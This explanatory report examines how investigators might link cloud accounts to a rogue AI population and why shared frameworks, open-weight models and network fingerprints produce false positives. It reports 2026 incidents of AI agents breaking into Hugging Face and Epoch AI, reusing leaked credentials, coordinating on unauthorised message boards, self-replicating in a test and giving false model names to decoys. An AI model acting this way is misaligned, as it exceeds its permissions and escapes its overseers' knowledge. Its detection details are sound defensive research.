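# False positives when linking cloud accounts to a rogue AI population: shared agent frameworks, open-weight models, cloud images and addresses

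## What linking accounts to a rogue AI population involves

A rogue AI population is a set of copies of an AI agent that run without permission from any accountable person or company, and that act together or share an origin. An agent here is a language model connected to software that lets it run commands and browse the web for long stretches without a person approving each step. Such a population would need computers, and an ordinary way to get them is to rent them from cloud providers under many separate accounts. Investigators who suspected this would look for traces the accounts share. Most such traces come from software, models and network services that anyone can use, so innocent customers leave them too.

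Suppose that two cloud providers each notice a customer whose machine works around the clock. Both machines run the same agent framework, the software around a model that gives it tools, instructions and a control loop (often called a harness or scaffold). Both hold the same open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Both started from the same cloud image, a prepared copy of an operating system and software. Nobody can tell from these three facts whether the two accounts have the same operator, meaning whoever controls them. Two hobbyists who followed the same installation guide would produce the same pair of machines as an AI system that had set up two copies of itself.

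Each of the three matches is an indicator, meaning an observation used as evidence that two accounts have the same operator. A fingerprint is an observable trait, or set of traits, that an investigator uses to recognise a piece of software, a model or an operator. A link is the conclusion that the two accounts do have the same operator. The link can be wrong even when every indicator is accurate, because both machines may run that framework for different operators.

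A false positive is an innocent account that has been flagged or linked. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the same kind of error. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. When Hugging Face staff submitted the intruders' commands to commercial AI models for analysis, the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the filters could not distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker.

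The base rate is the share of all examined accounts that belong to the rogue population. If that share is zero, every flag is a false positive, however accurate the test. If it is very small, false positives can still outnumber correct flags.

### The layers of an agent's stack, and who sees them

The weights are a file of trained parameters, which an inference server loads into memory to answer requests for text. The framework sends those requests, reads the answers and carries out the commands they contain. If the operator hosts everything on one rented machine, all of this runs on top of the cloud image. Outbound traffic leaves through a network exit, which gives it a public internet address, often one that many customers share. The operator rents the machine through an account with the provider, and that account has a means of payment attached.

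Four kinds of observer see parts of this. The cloud host rents out the machine. A model provider sells access to a model over the internet, and is involved only if the agent uses a hosted model. A visited website receives the agent's requests. An internet scanner tries addresses across the whole internet and records what answers.

| Layer | Cloud host | Model provider (hosted models only) | Visited website | Internet scanner |
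|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Disk and processor use, normally not the file itself | Knows which model it served | Can only infer the model from behaviour | A model name, if the server is open to the internet |
| Inference server | Open ports and traffic | Runs the server itself | Nothing direct | Software name and version, if exposed |
| Framework | Which outside services the machine contacts | Instructions and tool lists sent with each request | Request headers, timing, order of actions | A control panel left open |
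| Image | The image's identifier, if it came from the host's catalogue | Nothing | Nothing direct | Sometimes default services and settings |
| Network exit | Address and volume of traffic | Address | Address | Only addresses that answer |
| Account | Its own customer's record | Its own customer's record | Only an account on the site itself | Nothing |
| Payment | Its own customer's payment details | Its own customer's payment details | Only if the site charges | Nothing |

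No single observer has all the evidence. Account and payment records are the best evidence of who is responsible, but each company holds records only for its own customers. In the opening case, the German and American hosts would have to compare records to learn that one card paid for both machines. Because both customers downloaded their model, no model provider is involved, and a provider would have had the fullest view of an agent's instructions.

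A website under attack is in an even worse position, because the defender sees the effects of the agent's actions on its own systems but cannot question the model. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) call this position "blind and passive" in *Say Shibboleth*. They built decoy services that draw identifying behaviour out of an attacking agent, and picked the right model out of 15 candidates about 90% of the time. But they state explicitly that their method identifies what is carrying out an attack, whereas attribution has traditionally meant finding out who is behind it. In the one real campaign they describe, the security company Palo Alto Networks could name both the model (DeepSeek) and the framework (Hermes Agent) because the attacker had accidentally left session logs and configuration files exposed, a mistake investigators cannot count on.

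### Five claims that are easily confused

An investigator comparing two accounts might claim that they run models of the same family, run exactly the same weights, share a software stack, have the same operator, or belong to the same rogue population. The investigator can easily move from one of these claims to a stronger one without noticing that there is no new evidence for it.

A model family is a group of models that a developer has built on a common base. An agent's writing style or the name it uses for itself may point to a family, but neither shows which member of the family is running. In its technical report on the July attack, OpenAI mentions an internal model from the same family as Astra, which was then unreleased, but says it was a distinct model with different post-training. Post-training is the later stage of training, in which much of a model's behaviour takes shape.

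To show that the weights are identical, an investigator needs the file, a hash of it (a short code computed from the file that changes if any part of the file does), or the model provider's records. For an open-weight model, even a match proves little about who is using it, because everyone who downloads that release gets the same file. After the commercial filters blocked its staff, Hugging Face analysed the attack with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. An investigator who treated that model and a disk full of attack commands as signs of the intruder would have flagged Hugging Face, the victim of the attack.

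Matching weights don't show that two accounts share a framework, inference server or image, so the claim of a shared software stack needs separate observations of each. The evidence in the opening case supports no claim beyond a shared stack. A whole stack can be publicly available, including one built for break-ins. *Part 2* of andmagazine's series on AI intrusions relays an FBI alert of November 13, 2026 about hackers using ARTEX, an open-source framework for automated penetration testing. Two intrusions that used ARTEX may have nothing else in common.

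Showing that accounts have a common operator requires an operator-specific indicator, one that unrelated operators would rarely share, such as a private key or a payment card. If the same card paid for the German and the American machine, it is unlikely that two strangers rented them independently, although strangers can end up using the same stolen card or key.

Proving that accounts share an operator does not prove that they belong to a rogue AI population. A legitimate company may operate three hundred accounts. Linking them to a rogue population also requires evidence that no accountable person or company is running the agents, and that the agents coordinate or share an origin. Agents with the same operator may not act together, as figures in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) show. They investigated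 the July attack on OpenAI's premises on behalf of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety research group. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in the experiments concerned. About 1,200 of them found and used an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack. Most of the agents therefore took no part, although they shared an operator and an evaluation programme with the attackers.

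The same investigation also gives a reason not to treat the five claims as a ranking in which each claim requires all those below it. The group on the message board contained agents running two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model. An outside observer who required matching weights would have split one coordinated group in two.

### How investigators traced the agents of 2026

The July attack is the best documented attribution so far, and two organisations each held part of the evidence. On July 16 Hugging Face could describe the intruder's behaviour in detail, having reconstructed it from more than 17,000 recorded events. It recognised an autonomous agent framework that appeared to derive from a security-research harness. It did not know which model was running, or whether it was a hosted model with its safeguards defeated or an open-weight one, and it named no operator. The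 operator's identity mattered a good deal. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, thought the same intrusion by a Chinese company's model would have been an international crisis.

The other half was at OpenAI, where a monitoring tool raised an alert on July 19 about unusual activity in the company's research systems. At first nobody there connected it with Hugging Face. Responders then found that the agents had used an account at an outside storage company, which OpenAI's report calls Organization 1, as a staging area. On July 20 they found Hugging Face credentials in files preserved from that account and contacted Hugging Face, which confirmed that it had already replaced two of them in response to the break-in. According to the report, this match showed only that the two companies might be investigating the same incident. That caution was reasonable because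 the agents had found other Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset, where any intruder could have picked them up.

Two further matches made the link much stronger. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the hostname of OpenAI's internal package server and the same Organization 1 account. An unrelated intruder would have had little reason to leave either, let alone both. OpenAI could then check its own records of its agents' actions, which no outsider could have seen.

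The same report shows how innocent parties can be linked to an attack. The staging account belonged to a real user of Organization 1 whose credential had leaked onto the internet. The agents also took over a container that a customer was running at Modal, a cloud computing company, and relayed traffic through it. Linking every account that had handled the attack's files or traffic would have implicated both customers.

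Separate groups of agents can also use the same private key. On July 19, agents running a different internal model found signing-key material that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the package server, and used it to regain administrator access. The groups had the same operator, so linking them to one operator would have been correct, but claiming that all the key's users were one coordinated group would have required more evidence.

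A second case began outside any laboratory. The Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, found about 18,000 agent posts on a little-used German programming wiki, and set out its reasoning in collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. Agents there had traded answers to timed web-research tasks. The evidence varied a good deal in strength:

- Agents gave themselves names such as "OpenAIResearcher", which anyone could type.
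- Of roughly 17,000 edits, 98.5% came from addresses of Microsoft Azure, a cloud that OpenAI uses along with a great many other customers.
- Within minutes of an edit, the same page usually received a visit from addresses that OpenAI publishes as belonging to its own page-fetching tool.
- From June 21, visitors with human-like browsing patterns arrived from 13 addresses registered to OpenAI itself, and the mass posting stopped a day later.

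The first three observations fit an OpenAI model, but they would also fit an outside customer running that model on rented Azure machines. The researchers argued against this possibility because more than 3,700 self-given agent names appeared over six weeks, a scale that would be expensive for an outsider, and because OpenAI's safeguards for customers would probably have blocked some of the techniques the agents tried. The employee visits are the strongest evidence, because they suggest that someone inside the company already knew. OpenAI later acknowledged the wiki activity. A spokesperson told Reuters that it had no connection with the Hugging Face attack, which agrees with the researchers' view that these were two separate swarms. One operator therefore had at least two groups of agents misbehaving within weeks of each other, and merging them would have been a mistake even with the operator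 correctly identified.

Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how volunteers searched other sites for the odd names and reused phrases of the agents on the wiki, and reported likely activity on at least 14 websites. They could not trace most of those sites to any company, and outsiders have not confirmed much of the material. Some of the links are stronger than others. According to Inc. Russia, the researcher Kenneth DeGraff matched codes, document numbers and web addresses from the wiki against other sites. On a school wiki, agents had written one US Securities and Exchange Commission web address in ten different forms, and the same address appeared in the public click statistics of a link-shortening service at the University of Toronto. A public document number alone is weak evidence, since any student might cite it. Clusters of the same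 obscure references, in places where nobody would normally store them, are much harder to explain by coincidence, but they establish a common origin at most. DeGraff also found that some edits had come through cloud services and Tor, a network that hides a user's address.

In *Rogue Agents Investigation*, Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026) spent 48 hours investigating related activity, using only public data. They found that agents had reached staging environments (test copies of websites), but they could not rule out access to sensitive data because some of the agents' methods had erased records or made them inaccessible.

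A smaller incident in October followed the pattern of the July attack. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian account that draws on the news site BleepingComputer, describes about 40 agents probing the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation. Epoch AI logged tens of thousands of their requests and opened a channel through which the agents could message its staff, but it could not independently confirm which model was behind them. Trajectory Labs, the research company whose experiment it was, identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

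### No confirmed independent population

These agents were not a rogue population under the definition used here, because an accountable company had started them and could stop them, as OpenAI did when it shut down the evaluation. The press called many of them "rogue", which fits the everyday sense of the word because they broke rules and entered systems without permission. Some specialists object even to that use. Vishal Misra, a computing professor at Columbia University, said in Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* that the agents did what their training had rewarded, inside very lax sandboxes.

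As of late 2026, no AI population was known to rent its own machines and operate outside anyone's control. Sourbut (2026), writing in October in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, says that AIs have broken into systems and out of test environments, but that full escape is still hypothetical, though perhaps near. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with technological risks, told Gulf News that an escaped AI might arrange to run on an outside provider's hardware, either paying for the service itself or going unnoticed by whoever does pay. Part of this has worked in the laboratory. In a Palisade Research test covered in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, some models copied both their weights and their harness to another computer, after being instructed to do so in a network with deliberately planted weaknesses.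 Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist not involved in the project, knew of no one who had done this with language models in the wild.

Suspicion of AI involvement has exceeded the evidence at least once. During American technology outages in November, the Homeland Security secretary said a contact believed a superintelligence might be responsible, though he said he was 98 per cent certain the outages were not cyberattacks. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that investigations pointed to a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity.

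No rogue AI population has been confirmed, so there is none to test indicators against, and the base rate among cloud customers is unknown and may be zero. The laboratory swarms are an imperfect substitute. In the July, wiki and October cases, confirmation came from an organisation that had run the agents. If the operator were the AI itself, nobody could provide that confirmation, and the link would have to rest on the indicators alone.

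## Traces left by widely used agent frameworks

The developers of an agent framework choose the default port for its control panel, the headers on its web requests, its encryption library, and how many seconds a command may run before the framework stops it. Users who install the framework without changing these settings therefore leave much the same traces.

### Ports, page titles and request headers

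OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that acts on its owner's email, calendar and other services, uses port 18789 for its control panel by default. A port is a number that tells a computer which program should receive incoming traffic. The panel is a web page whose title identifies the software. For its survey *OpenClaw in the Wild*, the internet-scanning company Censys searched for pages titled "Moltbot Control" or "clawdbot Control". Both titles come from the project's earlier names. Peter Steinberger launched it as Clawdbot, renamed it Moltbot on 27 January 2026 after Anthropic raised trademark concerns, and had renamed it again by the end of that week. An old title may hint at when an owner installed the software, but more than 20,000 machines carried one of the two.

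Web requests carry a second set of traces in their HTTP headers, the lines that tell a website which browser is calling, which languages it prefers and what the request is for. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) recorded these headers for several agent frameworks in *Whose Agent Are You?*. In 93% of requests from AutoGen, two headers that should both name the browser disagreed. The first usually named Edge, and the second a version of Chrome that runs without a visible window. In 89% of requests from Browser Use, the headers describing the purpose of the request held combinations that no real browser sends. These combinations come with the software, so an accountant's price-checking script built on Browser Use would send them just as a rogue agent would.

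### The opening message of an encrypted connection

Most web traffic is encrypted with a protocol called TLS. The program opening a connection first sends an unencrypted message, the client hello, which lists the TLS versions, encryption methods and optional features the program supports. The content and order of those lists depend mainly on the program's encryption library. Investigators condense them into a TLS fingerprint, a string they can look up in a database. JA3 and JA4 are two common formats.

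Few developers write their own encryption library, so one TLS fingerprint usually covers many programs. In *Accurate TLS Fingerprinting using Destination Context and Knowledge Bases*, Cisco researchers Anderson and McGrew (2020) matched network records from a company site with logs showing which program on the site's computers made each connection. For the 100 most common fingerprints in May 2020, the median number of different program names per fingerprint was 24.5. That figure doesn't count the people using each program.

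They also tested a public list of fingerprints that the threat-intelligence project Abuse.ch had collected from malware. The list came with a warning that it might cause many false positives. Of the 68 fingerprints they could reconstruct, 59 matched harmless software such as Internet Explorer, Python and Java better than they matched malware. Twelve led to a million or more false positives within ten days at one site. The reason was that over 90% of the malicious connections in their data used the encryption library that comes with Windows, which Microsoft Office also uses.

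They addressed this by combining the fingerprint with the destination of the connection. When they guessed the most likely program from the fingerprint alone, they caught under 7% of malicious connections. With the destination added, they caught about 89%, and 99.9% of the connections they flagged were malicious. The gain was as large for some ordinary cloud tools. Guesses of "Docker", a program for running software in containers, were right 19% of the time from the fingerprint alone and 99.8% of the time with the destination. This method identifies the program, but it can't distinguish between two companies that both use Docker and fetch their containers from the same public registry.

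The 24.5 figure shouldn't be carried over to cloud accounts, because it comes from one enterprise in 2020 where nearly every computer ran Windows or macOS. Only about 0.01% of the data came from Linux, which runs on a great many rented machines. Newer measurements of agents confirm that the mechanism behind the figure does carry over. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) sent six web agents to decoy websites early in 2026, along with older automation tools and people browsing by hand. They found only 21 distinct JA4 fingerprints in 1,383 visits. OpenClaw, Claude for Chrome and Browser Use running on a local machine all shared fingerprints with a person using Chrome, as expected, since all three drive a copy of Chrome.

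Some hosted agents were much easier to identify. ChatGPT Agent gave the same fingerprint every time, and no other tool in the study gave it. A website that saw this fingerprint could reasonably conclude that ChatGPT Agent was visiting, but it couldn't tell which of OpenAI's customers had sent it.

### What a perfect score measures

Kang and colleagues report an accuracy of 100%, a figure that is easy to misread. They built a website with seven pages that required small interactions, such as finding a button that appears only when the mouse hovers over a panel. They sent six agents through it 30 times each. AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern all used the same model, while the computer-using agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI used their own companies' models. Thirty human participants did the same tasks, and three conventional web crawlers made 30 visits each.

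The team extracted four layers of features from each visit and trained a classifier, a large set of randomised decision trees, on 29 of each agent's 30 runs. They then tested whether it could label the remaining run, and repeated this until every run had been tested once.

| Features | Accuracy | Who could observe them |
|---|---|---|
| Timing of requests | 85.7% | The visited website; a cloud host approximately, from traffic volume |
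| HTTP headers | 82.0% | The visited website |
| TLS greeting and connection settings | 76.7% | The visited website; a cloud host sees only the greeting |
| Mouse, keyboard and page events | 100% | A visited website that runs its own logging script |
| All four together | 100% | A visited website that runs its own logging script |

The perfect scores depend on how each agent handles a page. Skyvern filled in forms without keystrokes because it writes values straight into the page. Only AutoGen and Browser Use clicked the hidden button. On network traits alone, the Anthropic, Google and OpenAI agents looked almost identical, and the classifier never recognised Google's agent from either its headers or its TLS features. The crawlers run no page scripts, so the researchers left them out of both tests that reached 100%.

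Encryption hides the most useful traces, headers and mouse movements, from a cloud host deciding whether to suspend an account. The host can still see the timing of the traffic and the greeting that opens a connection. Timing can reveal a good deal. In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) identified agents from encrypted traffic between users and 50 agent services, with an F1 score of 0.866. (F1 combines the share of guesses that are right with the share of cases found, and 1 is perfect.) They also guessed each user's type of occupation from the mix of agents the person used. For 49 real participants, the right answer was among their top three of 12 groups 69% of the time, against 25% for random guessing. Such guesses can narrow down a user's line of work, but they don't identify the individual.

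The experiment with the perfect score did not include unrelated operators running the same framework, which is the case that matters for linking accounts. The research team ran every agent visit itself. If twenty unrelated firms had each sent Browser Use to the site, a perfect classifier would have given all twenty the same label, and every answer would have counted as correct. A classifier can therefore score 100% at naming frameworks without being able to tell their users apart. Kang and colleagues list this among their limitations, noting that two agents with identical back-end systems and decision-making will be identified as the same system.

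Each framework also had only one operator, so the classifier may partly learn the operator's set-up rather than traits of the framework. A likely example is the order in which the agents listed their encryption methods. Browser Use and Skyvern used a different order from the other four agents, which the researchers trace to whether the host computer has hardware support for one method. An investigator could therefore separate users of the same framework who rent different kinds of machine, if they took the order for a framework trait, or link strangers who rent similar machines, if they took it for an operator's trait. The human visits have a related weakness. Participants used the researchers' laptop to protect their privacy, so the "human" network traits come from very little equipment.

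The researchers reran the test without the features most likely to reveal the source of a visit. The combined score stayed at 100%, and the scores for headers and TLS fell only slightly. This makes it more believable that the researchers were recognising frameworks. But the test had only one operator, so it can't show whether operators using the same framework can be told apart. Testing that would mean recruiting several operators, giving each the same framework and a number of accounts, and checking whether two accounts of one operator resemble each other more than two accounts of different operators do.

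Real conditions would also be harder for the classifier. After only three requests, its combined score was a little above 60%. The team didn't test it on later versions of the same agents and expects accuracy to fall as the software changes.

### Time limits, scheduling and masked secrets

An attacked server receives no mouse movements, so Pasquini and colleagues looked for framework traits that still show when an agent works through a command line. Their decoy services also identify models. For frameworks, they built a decoy that poses as the controller for a fleet of machines whose last software update has failed. An agent that breaks in finds credentials in a log and then has routine-looking work to do. At three points in that work, the framework tends to determine what happens more than the model does.

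Some frameworks mask secrets in a command's output before the model reads it, and they do so in different ways. Hermes Agent shortens certain tokens to their first six and last four characters. OpenClaw masks passwords that appear in web addresses, but Hermes Agent does not. OpenCode and Claude Code mask nothing. If an agent later tries to log in with a shortened credential, the way it was shortened points to the framework.

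Next the decoy holds a request open for 150 seconds without replying. Every framework limits how long the model waits for a command. Some kill the command at the limit, and others leave it running while the model continues, so the decoy's operator can learn a lot about the framework from who ends the connection and when. A request that the caller closes after 30 seconds fits only one of the frameworks the researchers examined. The last probe tests how the framework schedules commands. When a model asks for four checks in one step, some frameworks run them all at once and send the decoy overlapping requests, while others run them one at a time, so their requests never overlap.

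The researchers took the expected values from the source code of about twenty frameworks and tested the rules on attacks using the four just named. The rules identified the right framework in 92% of runs, ranging from 87% for Hermes Agent and OpenClaw to 96% for Claude Code. In 44% of all runs the answer came from a firm reading, and none of these were wrong. Another 47% depended on weaker readings, based on behaviour the model itself could have caused. Three weaker readings were wrong, and three short sessions gave no reading that singled out a framework. Claude Opus 5 ran only in Claude Code, so the test can't fully separate the effects of that model from those of the framework.

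The researchers could write the rules before seeing any attack because the time limits and masking patterns are in code that anyone can download. Every unmodified copy has them, so this result can't link operators. An investigator gains little by listing the time limit, the masking and the scheduling as three separate matches between two accounts, since one installation includes all three.

### How many innocent machines run OpenClaw

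The strength of a framework match as evidence depends on how many innocent customers would also match, and OpenClaw seems to be the only framework for which anyone has made a large-scale count. Censys saw the number of instances exposed to the internet grow from about 1,000 to 21,639 in under a week, by 31 January 2026, because the product was popular. This growth would have looked alarming to an investigator watching for a self-copying AI, since the same agent software was appearing on thousands of rented machines, at least 30% of them apparently at one provider, Alibaba Cloud.

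Later counts differ by more than a factor of ten. The security company SecurityScorecard first searched by page title and found 24,034 instances, and Techzine reports that the number had passed 40,000 by the time the company finished its report. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* gives that total as 40,214 instances on 28,663 internet addresses. By 12 February the company's count was above 135,000, according to Constantinescu's *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* (2026). In late March Etay Maor of Cato Networks ran a live search during a VentureBeat interview, which Claw Times reposted, and got almost half a million. Days later a security blogger got 63,070, in CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026).

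| Date in 2026 | Exposed instances | Basis of the count | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | 21,639 | Two page titles | Censys |
| Early February | 24,034, later 40,214 | Page title at first; the later total covered 28,663 addresses | Techzine; Infosecurity Magazine |
| 12 February | Over 135,000 | SecurityScorecard's updated scan | Constantinescu |
| Late March | Almost 500,000 | Live search of Censys data during an interview | Claw Times |
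| 31 March | 63,070 | Censys data, software label on four named ports, seen since the day before | CyberDesserts |

Some of the spread is real, because people kept installing the software and, after the February publicity, many owners closed the port or restricted it to their own machine. Much of the rest comes from differences in method. A search by page title misses panels with a different title. Searching for a program that announces its name finds fewer machines than recognising it from the pattern of its replies, and CyberDesserts estimates that counts from such methods can differ by a factor of 1,000 on the same day. Counts also depend on whether they cover instances or addresses, since SecurityScorecard found about 1.4 instances per address.

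The half-million figure is the hardest to accept. It is nearly eight times the 63,070 count, though both came from the same company's scan data in the same few weeks. Presumably the live search was broader and took in old records or pages that merely resembled OpenClaw's. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper that classifies AI agents, repeats the figure from earlier reports, so it isn't a second measurement. The count of 63,070 is the best documented, because the blogger published the query and the results for each port, and anyone with access can rerun the query. But it is one blogger's work from March, and it may well be out of date, since OpenClaw once grew twentyfold in a week.

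Even a perfect scan would miss most installations run by careful owners, because OpenClaw's documentation recommends reaching the panel through an encrypted tunnel, which hides it from scanners. Censys states that the software by default accepts connections only from its own machine, while Constantinescu states that it accepts them from anywhere. Under either account, the exposed machines are only some of the innocent ones. A cloud host that recognised OpenClaw from its outgoing traffic would also find the hidden installations.

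The machines in the March count were also concentrated at a few providers. About half were with three Chinese companies: roughly 14,000 at Tencent, 12,000 at Alibaba and 5,400 at Baidu. CyberDesserts relays press reports of mass installation events outside Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen, and of local governments subsidising companies that build on OpenClaw. An installation event could produce a batch of new accounts created on the same day in the same city, running the same software and perhaps set up from the same handout. These accounts would look very much like a population set up by one operator, even though each belonged to a different person.

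The number of users of other frameworks is largely unmeasured. Pasquini and colleagues chose Hermes Agent, OpenClaw and OpenCode as the most popular general-purpose agents but give no user numbers for any of them. Download totals would be a rough substitute at best, because one developer's automated tests can download a package hundreds of times, and a cloud host that offers a framework preinstalled can put it on thousands of machines after a single download.

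### Innocent agents that set off alarms

Flagging accounts only when they both run OpenClaw and behave suspiciously would not rule out false positives, because ordinary agents also behave suspiciously by the standards of rules written before agents existed. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* examines a week of alerts in June 2026 from Windows computers running the company's security software. Of the hits that AI agents caused on rules that block an action, measured by number of machines, 56% were on rules against stealing credentials and 29% on rules against running suspect programs.

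GStack, a popular add-on for coding agents, includes a browser-control skill that decrypts stored browser data as a password thief would. In another case, OpenAI's Codex tried to download the Python installer from the official site with a Windows tool that attackers often misuse for downloads. When that was blocked, it tried several variations and then switched to a second such tool. Security staff have long treated that kind of persistence as a sign of a human intruder at the keyboard, but Sophos now describes it as something harmless agents do routinely.

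GStack is the more worrying of the two for linking accounts. Two strangers who install it will trigger the same alert about browser credentials, through the same chain of programs. Both the shared framework and the apparent shared attack technique then come from one public add-on, but together they seem like much stronger evidence of a link than a shared framework alone.

Signs of evasion can also come from a framework's built-in features. The official documentation for Crawl4AI and Browser Use advertises ways to get past bot detection, and Fayolle and colleagues found that switching on such stealth modes often made the agents easier to detect. The resulting unusual fingerprint may look like an AI trying to hide, but it could equally come from a customer who turned on the stealth mode for a shopping-comparison project.

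Sophos admits that its data are thin, calling them a first pass, and says the shift in what counts as normal "is not large yet". The percentages are shares of the alerts that agents caused, with no total for agents that caused none, so no false-positive rate can be calculated from them. All the machines ran Windows. Some of the alerts may also have been justified, since Sophos could not establish why Cursor, a coding tool, tried to write a script to the Windows startup folder. The cases do show that an innocent agent can trigger several of these alerts during a normal job.

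### Are custom frameworks more telling?

A rogue population might run a framework that a person, or the AI itself, wrote for the purpose, rather than popular software. If two accounts shared a framework found nowhere else, the match would be much harder to explain as coincidence, because recognising software is nearly as good as recognising its operator, but only if no other operator has it.

It is hard to know that only one operator leaves a particular trace. Anderson and McGrew had a database of over 8,000 TLS fingerprints and still added 10 to 20 new ones on a typical day, because ordinary software keeps changing. A fingerprint that an investigator has never seen may therefore come from a recent software update. Specialised tools can also have more users than expected. Pasquini and colleagues cite a September 2025 news report that put downloads of Villager, an AI tool for penetration testing,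 at 11,000. Even if most of those downloads were repeats or automated, the rest could include many security firms and students.

Investigators may also fail to identify a custom framework. When the observed time limits and masking fit none of the four frameworks in the test, the method returns any remaining known candidates, or none. In a small trial on the open internet, the decoys identified one framework outside the test group, DeepSeek Harness, during a real attack attempt. Software with private code has no published defaults to compare. Two accounts that both come back as "unknown" have not matched each other, because they may be running different frameworks.

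Most custom frameworks are only partly custom. A developer who writes a new control loop will usually still drive Chrome, borrow a public automation library and use the operating system's encryption. The framework used in the July attack on Hugging Face appeared to derive from a security-research harness. Traits inherited from public code are as common as the code itself, so an investigator has to show that the matching traits come from the framework's private code.

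A private framework may also appear on many accounts for an innocent reason. A software agency may install its in-house agent for dozens of clients, each with its own cloud account and payment card. Investigators would be right to infer from the framework that the accounts share a supplier, but the clients would still be different operators who may not know of each other.

A rare framework is a good reason to look closer. The most useful evidence inside it is an indicator specific to one operator, such as the internal hostname that helped link the July attack to OpenAI.

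## Model fingerprints identify the model, not who runs it

Investigators can also try to identify the model an agent runs on. Researchers have published several methods for this since 2024, with reported scores above 90%. If the model is a popular open-weight one, a match between two accounts is weak evidence that they belong together, and a more accurate method would not make it much stronger, because everyone who downloads the model gets the same weights. The main exception is a stolen copy of a proprietary model, whose developer keeps the weights private.

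### Recognising a model from its answers

The most direct way to identify a model is to ask it questions. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *LLMmap*, started with about 50 candidate questions and kept the eight that worked best together. The candidates included questions about who had created the model, harmful requests meant to show how it would word a refusal, and sentences that mixed several languages. A small neural network compared the answers with those of 42 model versions and picked the right version over 95% of the time.

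Those models date from 2024 or earlier, so the score is mostly out of date, but how the researchers trained the network still matters for linking accounts. They ran each model under many combinations of system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and sampling settings (the rules for picking each next word at random), and trained the network to recognise the model whichever combination was in use. The network therefore learned to ignore choices that might distinguish one operator from another.

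Asking a model for its name is an unreliable way to identify it. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini identified itself as GPT-4, and a model called SOLAR identified itself as GPT-3. Pasquini and colleagues attribute most such mistakes to training on text from other companies' models, typically OpenAI's. An agent on a rented machine also normally takes instructions only from its operator, so an outsider can question the model only if the operator has left the server open.

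Writing style can identify a model without special questions. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, gave the same prompts to chat models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google and DeepSeek, and trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each. It identified the source of 97.1% of new answers, compared with 20% for guessing. Shuffling the words in each answer reduced accuracy only to 88.9%. Accuracy also stayed above 90% when another model paraphrased the answers or translated them into Chinese, so the classifier must be using more than a few characteristic phrases.

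These five models came from different companies, which makes them easier to tell apart. When Sun and colleagues tried four sizes of one open-weight model, Qwen2.5, accuracy fell to 59.8%, against 25% for guessing. The classifier can also only choose among models in its training data. When xAI's Grok was left out, the classifier attributed 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT. An investigator who encounters a new or obscure model may therefore get a confident but wrong answer.

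### Recognising a model from its actions

A website receives clicks and keystrokes from a visiting agent, but often little text. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) tested whether the clicks and keystrokes are enough to identify the model. They ran 14 models through one framework, Midscene.js, on two sets of Wikipedia research questions and two sets of Amazon shopping tasks. A script in the page recorded each click, scroll and keystroke, and the time between them.

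The highest reported F1 score, 96%, was for the most recognisable model, ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite. The average over all 14 models was between 73% and 79%, depending on the task set, and one model scored only 45% on one of the shopping sets. Guessing would give about 7%. The classifier also needs a fairly long visit. Its average score was 27% after ten recorded events and 72% after a hundred.

Changing the framework made the classifier useless. The researchers repeated the test with six of the models and a second framework, Browser Use. The table gives average F1 scores for one Wikipedia set and one Amazon set. Random guessing would score about 0.17.

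| Classifier trained on | Tested on Midscene.js | Tested on Browser Use |
|---|---|---|
| Midscene.js | 0.81–0.83 | 0.10–0.16 |
| Browser Use | 0.10–0.21 | 0.80–0.81 |
| Both | 0.75–0.81 | 0.74–0.78 |

The fingerprint is therefore specific to a model in a particular framework. Training the classifier on both frameworks solves the problem for those two, but it requires examples of every model in each framework. Investigators can't collect these in advance for a private framework they have never seen. If one operator ran the same model in two frameworks, a classifier trained on only one could easily report two different models.

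The classifier also had difficulty with unfamiliar models. Lugoloobi and colleagues left one model at a time out of the training data and tested whether the classifier could flag it as unknown. It usually did somewhat better than chance, but it did worse than chance with Seed-2.0-Lite on three of the four task sets, even though that model was the easiest to identify when it was included in the training data.

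Most of the roughly 90% accuracy reported in *Say Shibboleth* comes from agents naming their own model when they attack the decoy service. To open a session, an agent has to fill in a field for the model's name, which looks like a routine technical requirement. The decoy rejects placeholders and names that agents often borrow. The first accepted name was correct in 84% to 90% of attacks, depending on the decoy.

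Agents did not give their names consistently. In 32% of attacks they gave at least one false name, and in one attack Grok 4.6 sent 69 different strings. Pasquini and colleagues therefore also had the decoys demand free text, such as a justification for a software change, and compared its style with stored samples from each model. Style alone identified the right model in 36% to 54% of attacks. Guessing among 15 models would be right about 7% of the time, so style is informative, but an identification based on it alone would still be wrong about half the time or more.

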